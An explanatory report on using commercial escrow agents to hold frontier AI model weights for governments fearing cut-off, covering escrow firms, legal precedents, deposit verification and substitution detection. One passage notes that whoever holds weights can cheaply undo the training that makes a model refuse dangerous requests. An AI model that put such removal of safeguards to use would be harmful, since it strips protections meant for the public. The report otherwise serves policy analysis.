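# Commercial Technology Escrow Agents as Holders of Frontier AI Weights

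## What software escrow is and why it is suggested for AI weights

In software escrow, a supplier leaves a copy of its source code with an independent third party, called the escrow agent, which gives the copy to a customer if the supplier goes bankrupt or stops maintaining the product. The agent is generally a company that specialises in this work.

Governments that rely on AI models built abroad also worry that a foreign company, or its government, can cut off their access. One possible answer is to place a copy of the model outside the developer's control, on terms like those of software escrow. Commercial escrow agents are natural candidates to hold the copy because they already hold other companies' secrets under contract. Whether they could do so depends first on how closely an AI model resembles the software they hold now.

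### The ordinary case

Suppose a bank licenses a payment-processing program from a small supplier. The bank receives the program in compiled form, which its computers can run but its programmers cannot easily read or change. Fixing a fault or adapting the program to a new regulation requires the source code, the text that the supplier's programmers wrote. The supplier will not hand over this code, which is one of its most closely guarded trade secrets. But the bank does not want to depend on a program that nobody could repair if the supplier went out of business.

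So the bank and its supplier sign an agreement with an escrow agent. The supplier, called the depositor, sends the agent the source code and the documentation and tools that a stranger would need to maintain the program, and promises to send new versions at set intervals. The agreement lists the release conditions, which are the events that entitle the bank, called the beneficiary, to the deposit, such as the supplier's bankruptcy or its refusal to do maintenance that it owes. Lawyers tend to word these conditions plainly, since a bank with a broken payment system can't wait through a long dispute over a clause. The agent may also verify the deposit, which can mean anything from checking that the files are readable to building the program from the deposited code and comparing the result with the version the bank uses.

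Two years later the supplier goes bankrupt. The bank notifies the agent, the agent confirms that a release condition has occurred, and the bank gets the code, with a limited right to fix errors or continue development for its own use. But if bankruptcy law entitles the supplier's creditors to seize its assets, and the deposit counts as one of them, the bank may get nothing.

Meanwhile, the bank's payments keep running because the compiled program is on the bank's own machines. A government that uses a frontier model (one of the most capable models at the time) is usually in a worse position, because it sends its requests over the internet to computers that the developer controls. If the developer stops answering those requests, the service ends at once.

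### What a copy of the weights is worth

A trained AI model consists of its weights, which in the largest models are hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers. An automated training process, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers, adjusting them at great expense until the model performs well. A RAND report quoted in *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) says weights warrant special protection because they embody the computing power, processed data and improvements in method that went into training, and because in some cases a thief could use the full model for a tiny fraction of the training cost.

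Weights do nothing without supporting software and a large number of specialised chips. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning and colleagues, 2025) notes that even models that are free to download can be very expensive to run. Computing power is also unevenly spread. *Access is Not Safety* (Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey, 2026) puts Europe's operational AI computing power at roughly one tenth of that of the United States. A government hoping to rely on a deposit would need chips ready for it. It could then run the model for its own ministries and companies without the developer's service.

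That is also why developers are so reluctant to let copies out. The bank's supplier loses a trade secret if its code leaks, but an AI developer whose weights leak loses the product itself and any control over how people use the model. Patell and Guest (2026) point out in *Demonstrating Restraint* that anyone who has the weights can, at little expense, undo the training that teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests. The developer can close a customer's account for misuse, but it can't cut off someone who has a private copy or recall that copy.

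Keeping copies few would also make it easier for states to check that others are keeping to an AI agreement. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) explains that inspectors who want to monitor every use of a model have to know every place where it can run. One promising approach is therefore to confine the weights to a small number of sites, such as the data centre that trained the model and perhaps a few more. An escrow copy adds a site, so a treaty clause that requires escrow to make the promise of access believable could conflict with a clause in the same treaty that confines the weights so that members can monitor their use.

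### The access bargain

The reason to bear that cost is a bargain that several writers have proposed between states that host frontier developers and states that do not. States without frontier developers would accept limits on their own AI development, or common safety rules, in return for guaranteed access to frontier models. Dennis and colleagues compare the idea to Atoms for Peace, the American initiative that promoted peaceful uses of nuclear technology while trying to contain the danger of weapons. They argue that a state might do better by cutting its own AI investment and sharing in the benefits than by entering a risky race, if it finds the promise of access credible.

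A country that gives up its research programme in return for access has grounds to doubt the supplier's promise, because the supplier can withdraw access in an afternoon and rebuilding the programme may take years. Dennis and colleagues raise the possibility that frontier states will renege, and note that countries which had planned around the benefits could end up more vulnerable than if they had never been offered them. They think such schemes will probably need some mechanism to make the supplier keep its promise, though they do not propose escrow.

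The fear of a cut-off became much less hypothetical in June 2026, when a US export-control directive led the American developer Anthropic to suspend its Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all users, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). Washington later lifted the controls, but Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey still conclude that a private company grants access to the strongest cyber capability available to Europe, and that a foreign government can revoke it at its discretion. Stanford's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo that draws on an expert workshop held the same month, reports that the main reaction abroad was concern about an American "kill switch". The memo considers trading assured access for safety commitments and finds trust to be one of the chief obstacles, since other countries often do not see the United States as a credible long-term partner. The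 pressure on developers is not purely a matter of foreign policy. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* describes a dispute between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense over domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, after which the company was designated a "supply chain risk". It treats the episode as part of a wider attempt by Washington to show that it can reclaim control of frontier AI.

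A copy of the weights beyond the supplier's reach would reduce the need for this trust. How much depends on who holds the copy and when they receive it. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes two ways for members of a US-led partnership to use a jointly developed model. In one, they all connect to a central service, so they could be cut off. In the other, the partnership transfers the weights to a licensed company or public agency in each country, which adapts the model and runs it for local users. This protects the members well, but the supplier gives up exclusive control before anyone has broken a promise, and a frontier state may refuse for that reason. Escrow falls between the two. The developer hands over a copy of the weights early, but nobody runs it unless the supplier breaks the agreement.

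Some of the same authors also give reasons to prefer alternatives to escrow. Hatz and Andersson Lipcsey argue that access does nothing about the dangers of the models themselves, which call for a say in training and oversight. They would rather see mid-sized economies pool their resources and build their own models. The Stanford memo observes that "good enough" models, including open ones that anyone can download, may meet most of a country's economic and security needs. Both points seem right, and they weaken the case for escrow without removing it. A deposit gives no influence over how a developer trains its models, and a government content with an open model doesn't need a deposit. The case remains for governments that want frontier capability for a few demanding purposes, such as finding flaws in critical software before attackers do, and cannot yet build it themselves.

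### The party that ordinary escrow lacks

Most of the roles carry over from the bank's agreement. The state where the developer is based is the addition.

| Role | The bank's software | Frontier AI weights |
|---|---|---|
| Depositor | Software supplier | AI developer |
| Beneficiary | The bank | A government or group of governments |
| Escrow agent | Escrow firm | Escrow firm or some other custodian |
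| Depositor's home state | Usually indifferent to release | May want to block release |

In the bank's case, the people who might object to release are a failed company and its creditors. They can go to court, but they have no special power over the agent. With weights, the beneficiary most fears an order from the developer's home state to cut off foreign users. That order would meet the release condition just when the state was most determined to keep the model from foreigners. The developer might be willing to honour the agreement but have no lawful way to do so.

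The agent also has home states, meaning any state whose law binds it through its incorporation, owners, offices, staff or servers. If the developer's home state is one of them, that state's government can send its order to the agent as well.

In April 2025 Microsoft promised to store back-up copies of its code in a secure repository in Switzerland and to give European partners the legal right to use the code if a court ever required the company to suspend its services. It also promised to contest in court any government order to stop its European cloud operations. A year later two of its executives, Abu-Ltaif and Bullwinkel (2026), reported in *One year on* that this second promise was now legally binding in contracts with European national governments and the European Commission. They also described a partnership with Delos Cloud, a German provider, to keep services going in a crisis, but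 did not mention the Swiss repository. The arrangement is still the nearest working parallel to an escrow of weights, because it provides for a depositor that is legally barred from serving its customers. However, the pledge covers code, with no mention of model weights or an independent agent. If Microsoft itself keeps the repository, a government that can give orders to Microsoft may be able to reach it.

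### Escrow between rival states

Patell and Guest discuss escrow for a different purpose. They consider the possibility that the United States will acquire AI powerful enough to threaten the survival of other countries, or that its rivals will come to believe this and attack first. To lower that risk, the United States might want to show that it would not use such power against them. Promises alone would not be convincing, because an aggressive state could make the same promises as a peaceful one while waiting to act. Under their scheme, the United States would hand money, other assets or possibly computing resources to an independent third party, and get them back only if it kept its commitments.

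This is a bond. Under the bank's agreement, the bank wants the source code because it can use it, but the deposit in a bond need not be useful to the other side, as long as the depositor would hate to lose it. Weights fit the bond poorly because a developer that deposits a copy still has the original. They could still help deter a government from cutting off an ally, since the government would know that the ally would then receive the model permanently. The closer the model was to the frontier, the more the government would lose by doing so.

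Patell and Guest see problems with both the return date and the size of the deposit in their scheme. If the deposit is returned on a fixed date, an aggressive United States need only wait until then. They suggest instead keeping a large number of AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction indefinitely, while American users continue to work with them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips after a breach. Powerful AI might also create so much wealth that a sum that now looks enormous would seem trivial by the time it mattered, and a sum large enough to deter might never win political approval.

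Their third objection is that a state with such AI might take the assets back by force, with the same military capabilities it was using against its adversary. As a partial remedy, the third party could destroy the deposit as soon as it noticed an attack. The United States would then have to strike the adversary and the escrow at the same moment, which is harder than striking the adversary alone.

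Applied to weights, the first difficulty largely disappears, because a copy can stay in escrow indefinitely without depriving the developer of anything. The second returns in another form, because a model becomes less of a loss as it ages. The third gets worse. The developer still has the original, so a government that wants to block release only has to keep the copy from reaching the beneficiary. Destroying the escrowed weights would achieve this, whereas destroying a bond punishes the state that broke its word. If the agent is a company under that government's jurisdiction, a legal order might achieve the same result without force.

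Patell and Guest list escrow among their speculative mechanisms and think the United States would be very unlikely to agree to anything like it today. They do not discuss depositing weights, and they do not name a firm as the third party. A brief search found no published proposals to make a commercial firm the custodian of frontier weights. The licensed entities in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* could be private companies, but they would run the model from the start instead of storing it in case of a future breach. The idea of using an escrow firm is therefore an extension of what these firms already do for software. The industry is also changing, as NCC Group, one of the firms usually mentioned, sold its escrow business, Escode, in May 2026.

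### Four tests for a custodian

Any custodian of frontier weights, commercial or not, would have to do four things. It must keep the weights secret from thieves, who may include foreign intelligence services. It must keep them usable, so that the beneficiary receives a model that runs and is still useful. It must release them when a release condition occurs, even if a powerful government objects, and refuse to release them otherwise, whoever asks.

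Some of these demands conflict. An encrypted copy that nobody opens is easier to keep secret, but the agent can hardly vouch that it works. If no government can stop the agent from making a rightful release, governments will also have difficulty stopping a wrongful one.

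## The escrow firms, their owners and their work for public bodies

Whether a commercial firm could meet these demands depends partly on its experience and partly on its owners, who can change its policies or sell it. For example, the escrow agent serving customers who signed with Iron Mountain is now under its third owner in five years.

### From Iron Mountain to a private equity fund

Iron Mountain, an American company that mainly stores other companies' records, used to run an escrow business called Intellectual Property Management. NCC Group, a British cyber security company with its own escrow division, bought that business in June 2021 for $220 million (£156 million). CIR Magazine's *Iron Mountain to sell IPM business to NCC Group* reports that the business earned $21.6 million before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation in 2020, about two-thirds of its $32.9 million revenue.

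NCC Group wanted to win more business in North America and sell its other security services to Iron Mountain's customers (NCC Group, 2021). It renamed the combined division Escode in March 2024. By then the division was the world's largest provider of software escrow and verification and protected 16,000 organisations, according to NCC Group (2024).

NCC Group later decided to concentrate on cyber security. In January 2026 it agreed to sell Escode to entities controlled by funds of TDR Capital, a London private equity firm. NCC Group's *NCC announces Sale of Escode Business* (2026) gives Escode's enterprise value (its value before adjusting for cash and debts) as £275.0 million, about nine times its yearly earnings. The sale closed on 29 May, and NCC Group will continue to provide IT support and other services to Escode for a year, according to its *Completion of the sale of Escode* (2026).

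Escode now has 275 employees and over 9,000 customers, according to TDR Capital (2026). Its headquarters are in Manchester, and it also operates in the United States, the Netherlands and Australia. Revenue in the year to September 2025 was £66.5 million, or about £7,400 per customer. That revenue comes from many small contracts, and a deposit of frontier weights would be unlike any of them. If the weights attracted a foreign intelligence service, other customers' deposits could also be in more danger, and Escode's managers might reasonably decide to refuse the weights whatever the fee.

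TDR plans to expand Escode through product investment, acquisitions and a move into related software services. The investment could pay for some of the staff and equipment needed to hold an AI model. But private equity funds normally sell the companies they buy within several years, and TDR will probably do the same. An escrow that backs a long-term treaty would have to survive that sale and perhaps several more.

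The corporate structure also helps determine Escode's home states. TDR's entities bought a holding company in Jersey and a separate American company, so British and American law each bind parts of the business. Dutch and Australian law bind its operations in those countries. A government that wanted protection against an American cut-off would need to know whether the British part of Escode could keep the weights entirely outside the American part's control.

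### What a sale does to a deposit

When an escrow firm is sold, its customers' rights depend on how the buyer structures the purchase. In 2021 NCC Group bought substantially all the assets of Iron Mountain's escrow subsidiary, along with some related assets, according to its annual report (NCC Group, 2021). In an asset sale like this, the escrow agreements pass from one company to another, and an agreement may require the customer's consent to the transfer.

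In 2026 TDR's entities bought the companies themselves. In such a sale, the company that signed the escrow agreement keeps it under a new owner, so a clause that forbids the agent to transfer the agreement normally has no effect. A customer that wants a say in such a sale needs a separate change-of-control clause, which might let it object to the buyer or move its deposit elsewhere.

There is little sign that such clauses are standard. Escode's customer guide, *What is Software Escrow?* (2026), lists the clauses the firm considers essential, from the frequency of deposits to the handling of disputes, and none covers a sale of the escrow agent. The guide gives a change of ownership as a common release condition, but this refers to a sale of the software supplier. Customers with enough bargaining power can ask for additional clauses.

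The 2021 acquisition required the approval of NCC Group's shareholders, as Davis Polk's *We are advising the sponsor on the acquisition and the joint bookrunners* notes. Iron Mountain's customers had no formal say. NCC Group told them in a web page of questions and answers, *About the Acqusition*, that their deposits would stay in Iron Mountain's physical and electronic vaults and that they would deal with the same staff as before. This would reassure a bank, but a government with weights in escrow would now have to trust both NCC Group and Iron Mountain, whose vault still held the copy.

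Unlike customers, UK ministers can examine a purchase that may endanger national security, and can then impose conditions, block the purchase or undo it. The National Security and Investment Act 2021 gives them this power and requires buyers in certain sectors, including artificial intelligence, to notify the government before completing a purchase. An escrow firm that only stores weights might not count as an AI business under the Act's definitions, but ministers can also examine purchases outside the listed sectors, so they could stop a hostile buyer from acquiring Escode. NCC Group made the 2026 sale conditional on approval from "certain antitrust and other regulatory authorities" without naming them, so it is unclear whether ministers examined that deal under the Act.

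This only partly protects a foreign beneficiary. The Act protects British security, and another government could lobby ministers but would have no veto. An order to undo a sale also cannot retrieve weights that the new owner has already copied.

An escrow agreement for weights could do better by requiring the agent to announce a sale well in advance and allowing the deposit to move to another agent before the sale closes. Both the developer and the beneficiary would want this right, since one may trust a buyer who alarms the other. The old agent would then have to prove that it had destroyed its copy, which is hard to do with digital files.

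### Domain registration data

The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), a non-profit that coordinates internet domain names, runs a public programme that has already moved a very large number of deposits from one escrow agent to another. ICANN requires registrars, which sell individual names to the public, and the registries that run generic top-level domains such as .org to keep copies of certain registration data with an escrow agent. It does so because a registrar's customers might be unable to prove that they owned their websites' names if the registrar collapsed and its records vanished.

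ICANN's *Registrar Data Escrow Program* lets registrars use an agent that ICANN has designated, at no charge, or pay for another from an approved list. According to ICANN's *FAQs*, all agents must follow the same technical specifications, and each registrar may use only one agent. For registries, Escode's *Registry Data Escrow* describes how the firm checks that the files are complete, accurate and in the right format before it stores them in encrypted form. A computer can check these deposits quickly because they are mostly names and contact details, but testing a frontier model is a much larger job.

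In 2023, after a competitive tender, ICANN made DENIC Services, an affiliate of the registry for Germany's .de domain, its only designated escrow agent for registrars (ICANN, 2023). DENIC Services replaced NCC Group, which had taken over the work from Iron Mountain and had to give it up from November 2024. DENIC expected around 2,500 registrars, with some 219 million domain names, to use its service.

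ICANN's *Registrar Data Escrow Agent Transition Resources* describes how registrars moved from NCC Group to DENIC. A registrar first signed an agreement with DENIC and made a successful deposit there. ICANN declared the registrar's agreement with NCC Group at an end only after that, so the registrar always had a valid deposit with at least one of the two firms.

Weights could move in the same way, but two firms would hold a copy during the changeover. A leftover copy of the weights would be a more serious problem than leftover registration data, which soon goes out of date, because a thief could still use last year's weights.

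ICANN's lists also show some of the other agents that do this kind of work. ICANN's *Registry Data Escrow* lists eight agents for registries, and its contact details still include NCC Group's. Some of the agents on the two lists are very different from a commercial escrow firm.

| Agent | Main home state | Kind of body | Holds data for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escode | United Kingdom | Escrow firm owned by a private equity fund | Registries |
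| DENIC Services | Germany | Affiliate of the .de registry | Registrars and registries |
| Escrow4all | Netherlands | Escrow firm | Registries |
| China Internet Network Information Center | China | The .cn registry | Registrars and registries |
| MSK-IX | Russia | Joint-stock company that runs an internet exchange | Registrars and registries |
| TWNIC | Taiwan | The .tw registry | Registries |

A firm's home state can be more complicated than such a table shows. Domain Incite, a news site about the domain industry, points out that NCC Group, a British company, held its contract with ICANN through its American subsidiary. DENIC Services added storage in North America to serve registrars around the world.

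The presence of Chinese and Russian agents does not show that governments accept custodians in rival countries. Each registrar decides where to deposit its own records, and a leak would harm the people named in them but give nobody a new military capability. No American developer could treat depositing its weights with a Chinese agent as lightly.

#### When a registrar or registry fails

In March 2019 ICANN ended the accreditation of AlpNames, a domain registrar, and looked for another company to take over its customers. About 680,000 domain names in 269 top-level domains had to be moved (ICANN, 2019). ICANN's procedure for such cases begins by checking whether the registration data is available from escrow or another source (ICANN, 2019). Domain Incite reported that these transfers often rely on escrowed data, but AlpNames used an outside company, LogicBoxes, which may have had current records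 of its own.

Registries fail less often. When one does, ICANN can bring in an emergency operator to keep its domain working. The first case was .wed, run by a registry called Atgron. Domain Incite reports that Atgron switched off its public lookup service for a week in December 2017. ICANN then handed the domain to Nominet, the British registry for .uk, although only 39 names remained in it. Nominet also took over .desi in 2023, with 1,743 names, and later .nowruz, with about a dozen. None of the accounts of these takeovers confirms that an escrow agent released a deposit.

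Atgron fought the end of its .wed contract through mediation and arbitration until October 2020, but Nominet took over within days, so customers did not have to wait almost three years for a decision. The same sequence could in principle work for weights, with a temporary operator running the model while the parties argued over whether the developer had broken its commitments. The operator would have to keep the weights from the beneficiary until the dispute was over.

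ICANN can act this fast because it has measurable thresholds. It can step in when a registry's lookup service is down for more than 24 hours in a week, which its own probes detect. ICANN says that a registry's failure to make its escrow deposits can also count as an emergency. An escrow for weights could likewise make a set number of days without service one release condition and a missed deposit another.

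An escrow scheme for AI weights could not copy ICANN's position. Registries and registrars need a contract with ICANN to do business, and ICANN can end that contract. It also chooses the escrow agents and the emergency operators. No comparable body has authority over both the United States and a government that depends on an American model. If Washington ordered a developer to stop its deposits, the missed deposits would breach the thresholds, but this would not force compliance.

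### Voting-system source code

American states have used escrow for election software because they want a trustworthy record of the code that counts votes and a way to maintain it if the vendor fails. In California, counties may not use a voting system until its source code is in an approved escrow facility. The state's elections code, as Counsel Stack publishes it, gives the vendor or county ten business days after the system is approved to arrange the deposit. The agency that tested the system must send the code directly to the facility, so the vendor cannot substitute another version. A similar rule would suit AI models. An outside evaluator could test a model and pass the same copy to the escrow agent, which would make it harder for a developer to deposit a weaker model than the one it sells.

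The California Secretary of State's *California Code of Regulations* gives the state close control over escrow agents. The Secretary of State, who oversees elections, certifies each escrow company and approves each facility, which must be in California. Inspectors may arrive without notice. The state can withdraw its approval from a facility that breaks the rules, after 30 days' notice and a hearing if the facility requests one. If the Secretary orders a transfer, the company must comply within 24 hours.

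The escrow company and the vendor must not have any direct or indirect financial interest in each other, and even shares in the vendor would count. For frontier weights, such a rule would also have to cover the agent's owners, because a private equity firm can own an escrow agent through one fund and hold shares in an AI developer through another. California's rules require a company to report a new name within five days, but they do not directly address a change of owner or impose an equivalent duty to report one.

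In other respects the rules require less than weights would need. The company does not have to verify what the vendor deposits, although the state may audit it. The building requirements cover humidity, temperature, magnetic fields, power cuts and restricted access, and each deposit must have its own container. These requirements are sensible for preserving discs and tapes, but nothing in them suggests they were meant to keep out a foreign intelligence service. When a county asks for the code, the vendor can object in a sworn statement that the conditions for access do not exist, and the company must then refuse access and keep the deposit. A developer under pressure from its own government could use the same procedure to delay a release of weights.

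Other states differ on whether a private agent is necessary. The Michigan Legislature's *Michigan Election Law* requires vendors to put source code in escrow and limits the secretary of state to analysing and testing it. Colorado allows the vendor to deposit its software with either the secretary of state or an independent agent whom the secretary approves, according to Counsel Stack's *Colorado Statutes* (2026). In Illinois, the State Board of Elections holds the code itself in a safety deposit box, according to Justia's *Illinois Administrative Code*. California forbids election authorities to store their own source code.

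Illinois does not need an escrow firm because a vendor that wants to sell there has to accept the state as custodian. An AI developer would be very unlikely to deposit its weights with the government that stands to receive them, which is a good argument for an independent agent. California can discipline its escrow companies because it has authority over the companies, their buildings and vendors' access to the market. In a dispute over weights, however, the developer's home state and the beneficiary might each claim authority over the agent and give it opposite orders.

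### What firms sell as AI escrow

Escrow firms already advertise services for AI. Escode's guide describes a deposit that contains a model's weights, the structure of its training data, its training settings and its hardware requirements. This is close to what a government would need to run a frontier model, so the firm at least knows which materials to request.

Escode's prices suggest a much smaller product than secure storage for frontier weights. Its general rates for software are £750 to £1,250 to set up an escrow agreement and £1,400 to £1,850 a year to maintain it. Verification starts at £1,500 and can exceed £15,000. These fees would hardly cover the cost of guards at a site that held frontier weights. A typical customer might be a hospital that uses a specialised model for reading scans, built by a small company that could go bankrupt. The hospital needs the model, but few criminals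 would go to great lengths to steal it.

Codekeeper's *AI escrow* advertises a rival service from $599 a month for one AI application. The firm copies the deposit every day and checks for missing files every month. For a higher fee, it will rebuild the application up to four times a year to show that the deposit works. Another service, from $1,799, keeps the application's rented computers paid for and running for an agreed period while the customer recovers. This service depends on companies willing to rent out the computers, and a government order might stop them too.

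Codekeeper lists the European Parliament among its customers but does not explain what the Parliament uses it for. On its product page, the firm does not state who owns it or where it has its headquarters. A government would need to know both to work out which other governments might give the firm orders.

The page also lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google Gemini among the models that the service covers, but its answers to customers' questions show that Codekeeper does not hold their weights. A company that uses a model through a provider cannot deposit that model's weights. It can deposit what it has built around the model, such as its prompts and settings, and any adapted version that it has the right to copy.

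Escode's guide has a similar provision for applications that depend on someone else's model, under which the deposit includes the access keys for that model. If the small company that built the application goes bankrupt, the customer can use the keys to keep sending requests to the model's large developer. The keys are worthless if that developer stops answering requests, so they don't protect a government against the cut-off it fears.

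The usual release conditions have the same bias. Both firms mention insolvency, an end to support and a serious breach of contract. A government order to suspend service might count as an end to support or a serious breach, depending on the wording. Codekeeper also lets the parties write their own conditions. Neither firm's description covers an order that forbids the developer or the agent to go through with a release.

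Neither firm names a frontier developer that has deposited the weights of its leading model, though a developer might well keep such a deposit secret. Developers have little commercial reason to put weights in escrow, because their ordinary customers rent access to the models and have no right to a copy of the weights. A government would have to give them a reason, through a large enough contract or a legal requirement.

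## Depositing, testing and updating a frontier model

Developers of leading closed models rarely publish their models' sizes. Kimi K3, which the Chinese developer Moonshot AI released in July 2026, gives a good idea of the technical work a frontier deposit would involve, because anyone can download it and several teams have described what it takes to run. Its weights consist of 2.8 trillion numbers, called parameters. Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), ranks it behind the strongest closed models of that month, Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A deposit of either of those models could well be larger.

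### Receiving and storing the files

The size of a deposit depends on how precisely the developer stores each parameter. The 2.8 trillion parameters of Moonshot's K3 would fill 5.6 terabytes (TB) at two bytes each, a common format, and 1.4 TB at four bits each. A connection of 10 gigabits a second would copy the larger version in about 75 minutes and the smaller in about 19. Moonshot published K3 in four-bit form, and the files on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, total 1.56 TB, which would take about 21 minutes to copy. They exceed 1.4 TB partly because Moonshot left some parts of the model uncompressed, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard*.

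An agent could therefore receive such a model within an afternoon and keep it on one large hard drive. Verifying what has arrived is harder. The developer would send a list of the files with a checksum for each, which is a short code calculated from the file's contents that changes if even one digit of the file does. The agent repeats the calculation on its own copy, and if the codes match, nothing was lost or changed in transit. It should repeat this check periodically and keep a second copy at another site, because drives fail and stored files can decay.

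Escode's *Software Escrow Depositing & Documentation* describes storage with round-the-clock monitoring, access controls and full audit trails. Frontier weights would also need encryption, and the agent would have to look after the key as carefully as the files, since the weights can't be used without it.

The agreement must specify which version of the weights the developer deposits. According to Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, the company prepared the model for four-bit use during the later stages of training, so the four-bit weights are the finished product. Another developer might train a model at 16 bits per parameter and compress it afterwards to serve customers more cheaply. The beneficiary would need the compressed version to reproduce the service, but the larger version would be a better starting point for further training. Depositing both would add little to the cost of storage.

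### What has to come with the weights

To turn the weights into a working service, the beneficiary's team also needs:

- inference code, which loads the weights onto the chips and does the calculations that produce an answer
- a tokenizer, which cuts text into the numbered pieces, called tokens, that the model works with, and a program that puts each request into the exact format the model learned in training
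- a configuration file, which gives the number and arrangement of the model's layers
- safety classifiers, separate programs that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones
- documentation of the settings, the known faults and the steps for starting the service
- suitable chips, with a record of the types on which the developer has run the model.

Inference code is likely to cause the most trouble. K3's files include a configuration and programs for encoding text and images, but Moonshot relies on separate open-source engines to run the model for outside users. K3's unusual design conflicts with most of the assumptions built into such engines, according to LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026). One of these engines, SGLang, added support with help from Moonshot and the chipmaker NVIDIA. vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026) describes how the developers of that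 rival engine had to redesign how it stores and reuses earlier calculations. On release day, vLLM could offer K3 only as a ready-made software package, because the model depended on a complicated set of other programs, some unfinished.

These engineers had the developer's help, which the beneficiary's engineers might not have after a cut-off. A deposit should therefore contain the complete, working software package as well as its source code. A closed developer probably runs its models on its own engine, written for its data centres and tied to other internal tools. It would have to deposit those tools too, or adapt the model to a public engine and show that the answers remain as good.

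A fault in the engine can make a sound deposit look defective. A user reported on Hugging Face that they had tried to run K3 on 16 NVIDIA H200 chips, each with 141 gigabytes (GB) of memory. The weights should have taken up about 98 GB of each chip, but they took up 130 GB with vLLM's software for K3, which made the chips unusable for running the model. Doubling the number of chips reduced this only to 127 GB. SGLang loaded the same files at about 103 GB per chip, so the fault lay in vLLM's software, not the files. An agent that tested the deposit with only vLLM could easily have blamed the developer.

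Small omissions from a deposit can also make a model less reliable or slower. K3 writes out its reasoning before it answers, and the user's software has to send this earlier reasoning back with each new message. Moonshot warns that answer quality may otherwise become "highly unstable". A government team without that documentation might conclude that it had received a poor model. vLLM's K3 service produced 118 tokens a second for a single user on 16 chips, and 370 when a small second model drafted text for K3 to check. A deposit without the second model would still work, but at about a third of the speed.

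Developers may be less willing to include the classifiers, because someone who knows how a classifier works can look for ways around it, and the same classifier may be protecting the developer's other customers. But a beneficiary that receives only the weights gets a model without some of its protections, so the agreement would need to specify who supplies a replacement.

### From a file check to a full rebuild

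Escrow firms sell verification in grades. Escode's most basic check confirms that a source-code deposit contains the expected files and that they are readable and free of viruses. In the next grade, the software supplier builds the program from the deposited code on its own machines while an Escode consultant watches. This can miss a tool that the supplier forgot to deposit but already has on its machines. For a higher fee, Escode builds the program itself in a clean environment. Two further grades recreate the whole production system, one at the supplier's site and one independently. The consultant writes down every step, and the report goes into the deposit to guide anyone who has to repeat the work.

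Codekeeper offers three grades of service for AI. The first is an automated scan for missing or damaged files, the second also tracks changes to the model and its training data, and in the third, engineers try to rebuild and run the system in isolation. Codekeeper's *What is AI escrow?* warns that an AI deposit may pass the file check and still fail in practice, for example because it refers to outside data missing from the deposit. These descriptions come from the firms themselves, and they give no figures for how many deposits prove incomplete and do not identify the largest model either firm has tested.

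Nobody compiles weights, so for a model the equivalent of building the program is loading it and getting sensible answers.

| Grade for source code | Equivalent for weights | What it leaves unproven |
|---|---|---|
| File check | Compare the files and checksums with the developer's list | That the files form a working model |
| Build on the supplier's machines | Watch the developer load the deposited files and run test questions | That the model runs without the developer's own tools |
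| Independent build | Load and run the model on the agent's chips, using only the deposit | That it can serve many users |
| Independent copy of the production system | Run the model with its classifiers and other software under realistic demand | That it is the model customers use |

The last two grades require expensive hardware. K3 uses only 104 billion of its parameters for any one token, but different tokens use different ones, so the whole model has to be in memory. According to vLLM, K3 barely fits on a server with eight of NVIDIA's B300 chips, and needs at least 16 of the earlier B200s. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) values a cluster of 100,000 AI chips at three to five billion dollars, or $30,000 to $50,000 per chip. At that rate, eight chips would cost $240,000 to $400,000 and sixteen twice as much, and a small buyer would probably pay more. Escode's listed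 verification fees would cover only a small fraction of these sums.

Renting the chips for a few days would be far cheaper, but it would put the decrypted weights on another company's machines, where they would be poorly protected against theft by a foreign intelligence service.

### Is it the model in service?

A developer could deposit last year's model under this year's name, either by mistake or because it or its government never wanted the beneficiary to have the real model. The files would match their checksums, since the developer supplied both, and the model would load and answer questions well. An agent could run every test in the table without noticing that it had the wrong model.

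One remedy is to compare the deposit's checksum with that of the weights running in the live service. The developer controls those servers, however, and could report a false checksum. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes how a protected area of the chip could instead calculate the checksum of the weights and code the chip is running, then sign the result with a secret key stored in the chip. As of November 2024, NVIDIA's version worked on only one chip at a time, so it could not have covered a model of K3's size. Newer chips may have removed that limit. The paper also casts doubt on whether existing chips could resist a well-resourced state, which matters here because the developer's home state may be the party that wants to deceive the agent.

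An honest developer can also fail this test, because compressing the weights or rearranging them for a particular chip before deployment changes the checksum. The developer would have to deposit the exact files it serves, or include the conversion program so the agent could repeat the conversion and compare the results.

It would also not be enough for an outside evaluator to deposit the copy it tested, as California requires for voting software, because AI developers often change a model between giving it to evaluators and releasing it. The same paper suggests keeping a tamper-resistant record of every change, which would let an inspector confirm that the released model is a slightly modified version of the tested one.

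#### Comparing answers

The agent can do another test with less help from the developer by sending the same questions to the deposited model and the live service and checking whether the answers are about equally good. Moonshot AI already publishes such a tool for its open models, after finding widespread differences between its own service and those of other companies running the same weights. Moonshot's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes six checks, including image questions, programming tasks, and competition mathematics that requires very long answers. The long answers expose damage from compression that short tests miss. Running the full set on a model earlier and smaller than K3 took about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each.

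Moonshot's experience also shows how hard the results can be to interpret. Many of the poor scores came from companies that had the correct weights but ran them with the wrong settings. If a deposit scores badly, the developer can blame the agent's setup, and may be right. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, has called for a standard suite of tests for hosted open models. He notes that it would be easy to write if models reliably gave the same answer twice, but their answers generally vary because they choose each token partly at random.

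The agent therefore has to compare averages over many questions. Suppose the live model solves 80 per cent of problems and a weaker substitute solves 75 per cent. By the usual statistical formula, the agent would need to give each model about 1,100 problems to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm. If the service reveals the probabilities the model assigns to each possible token, the agent can compare those directly, using far fewer questions.

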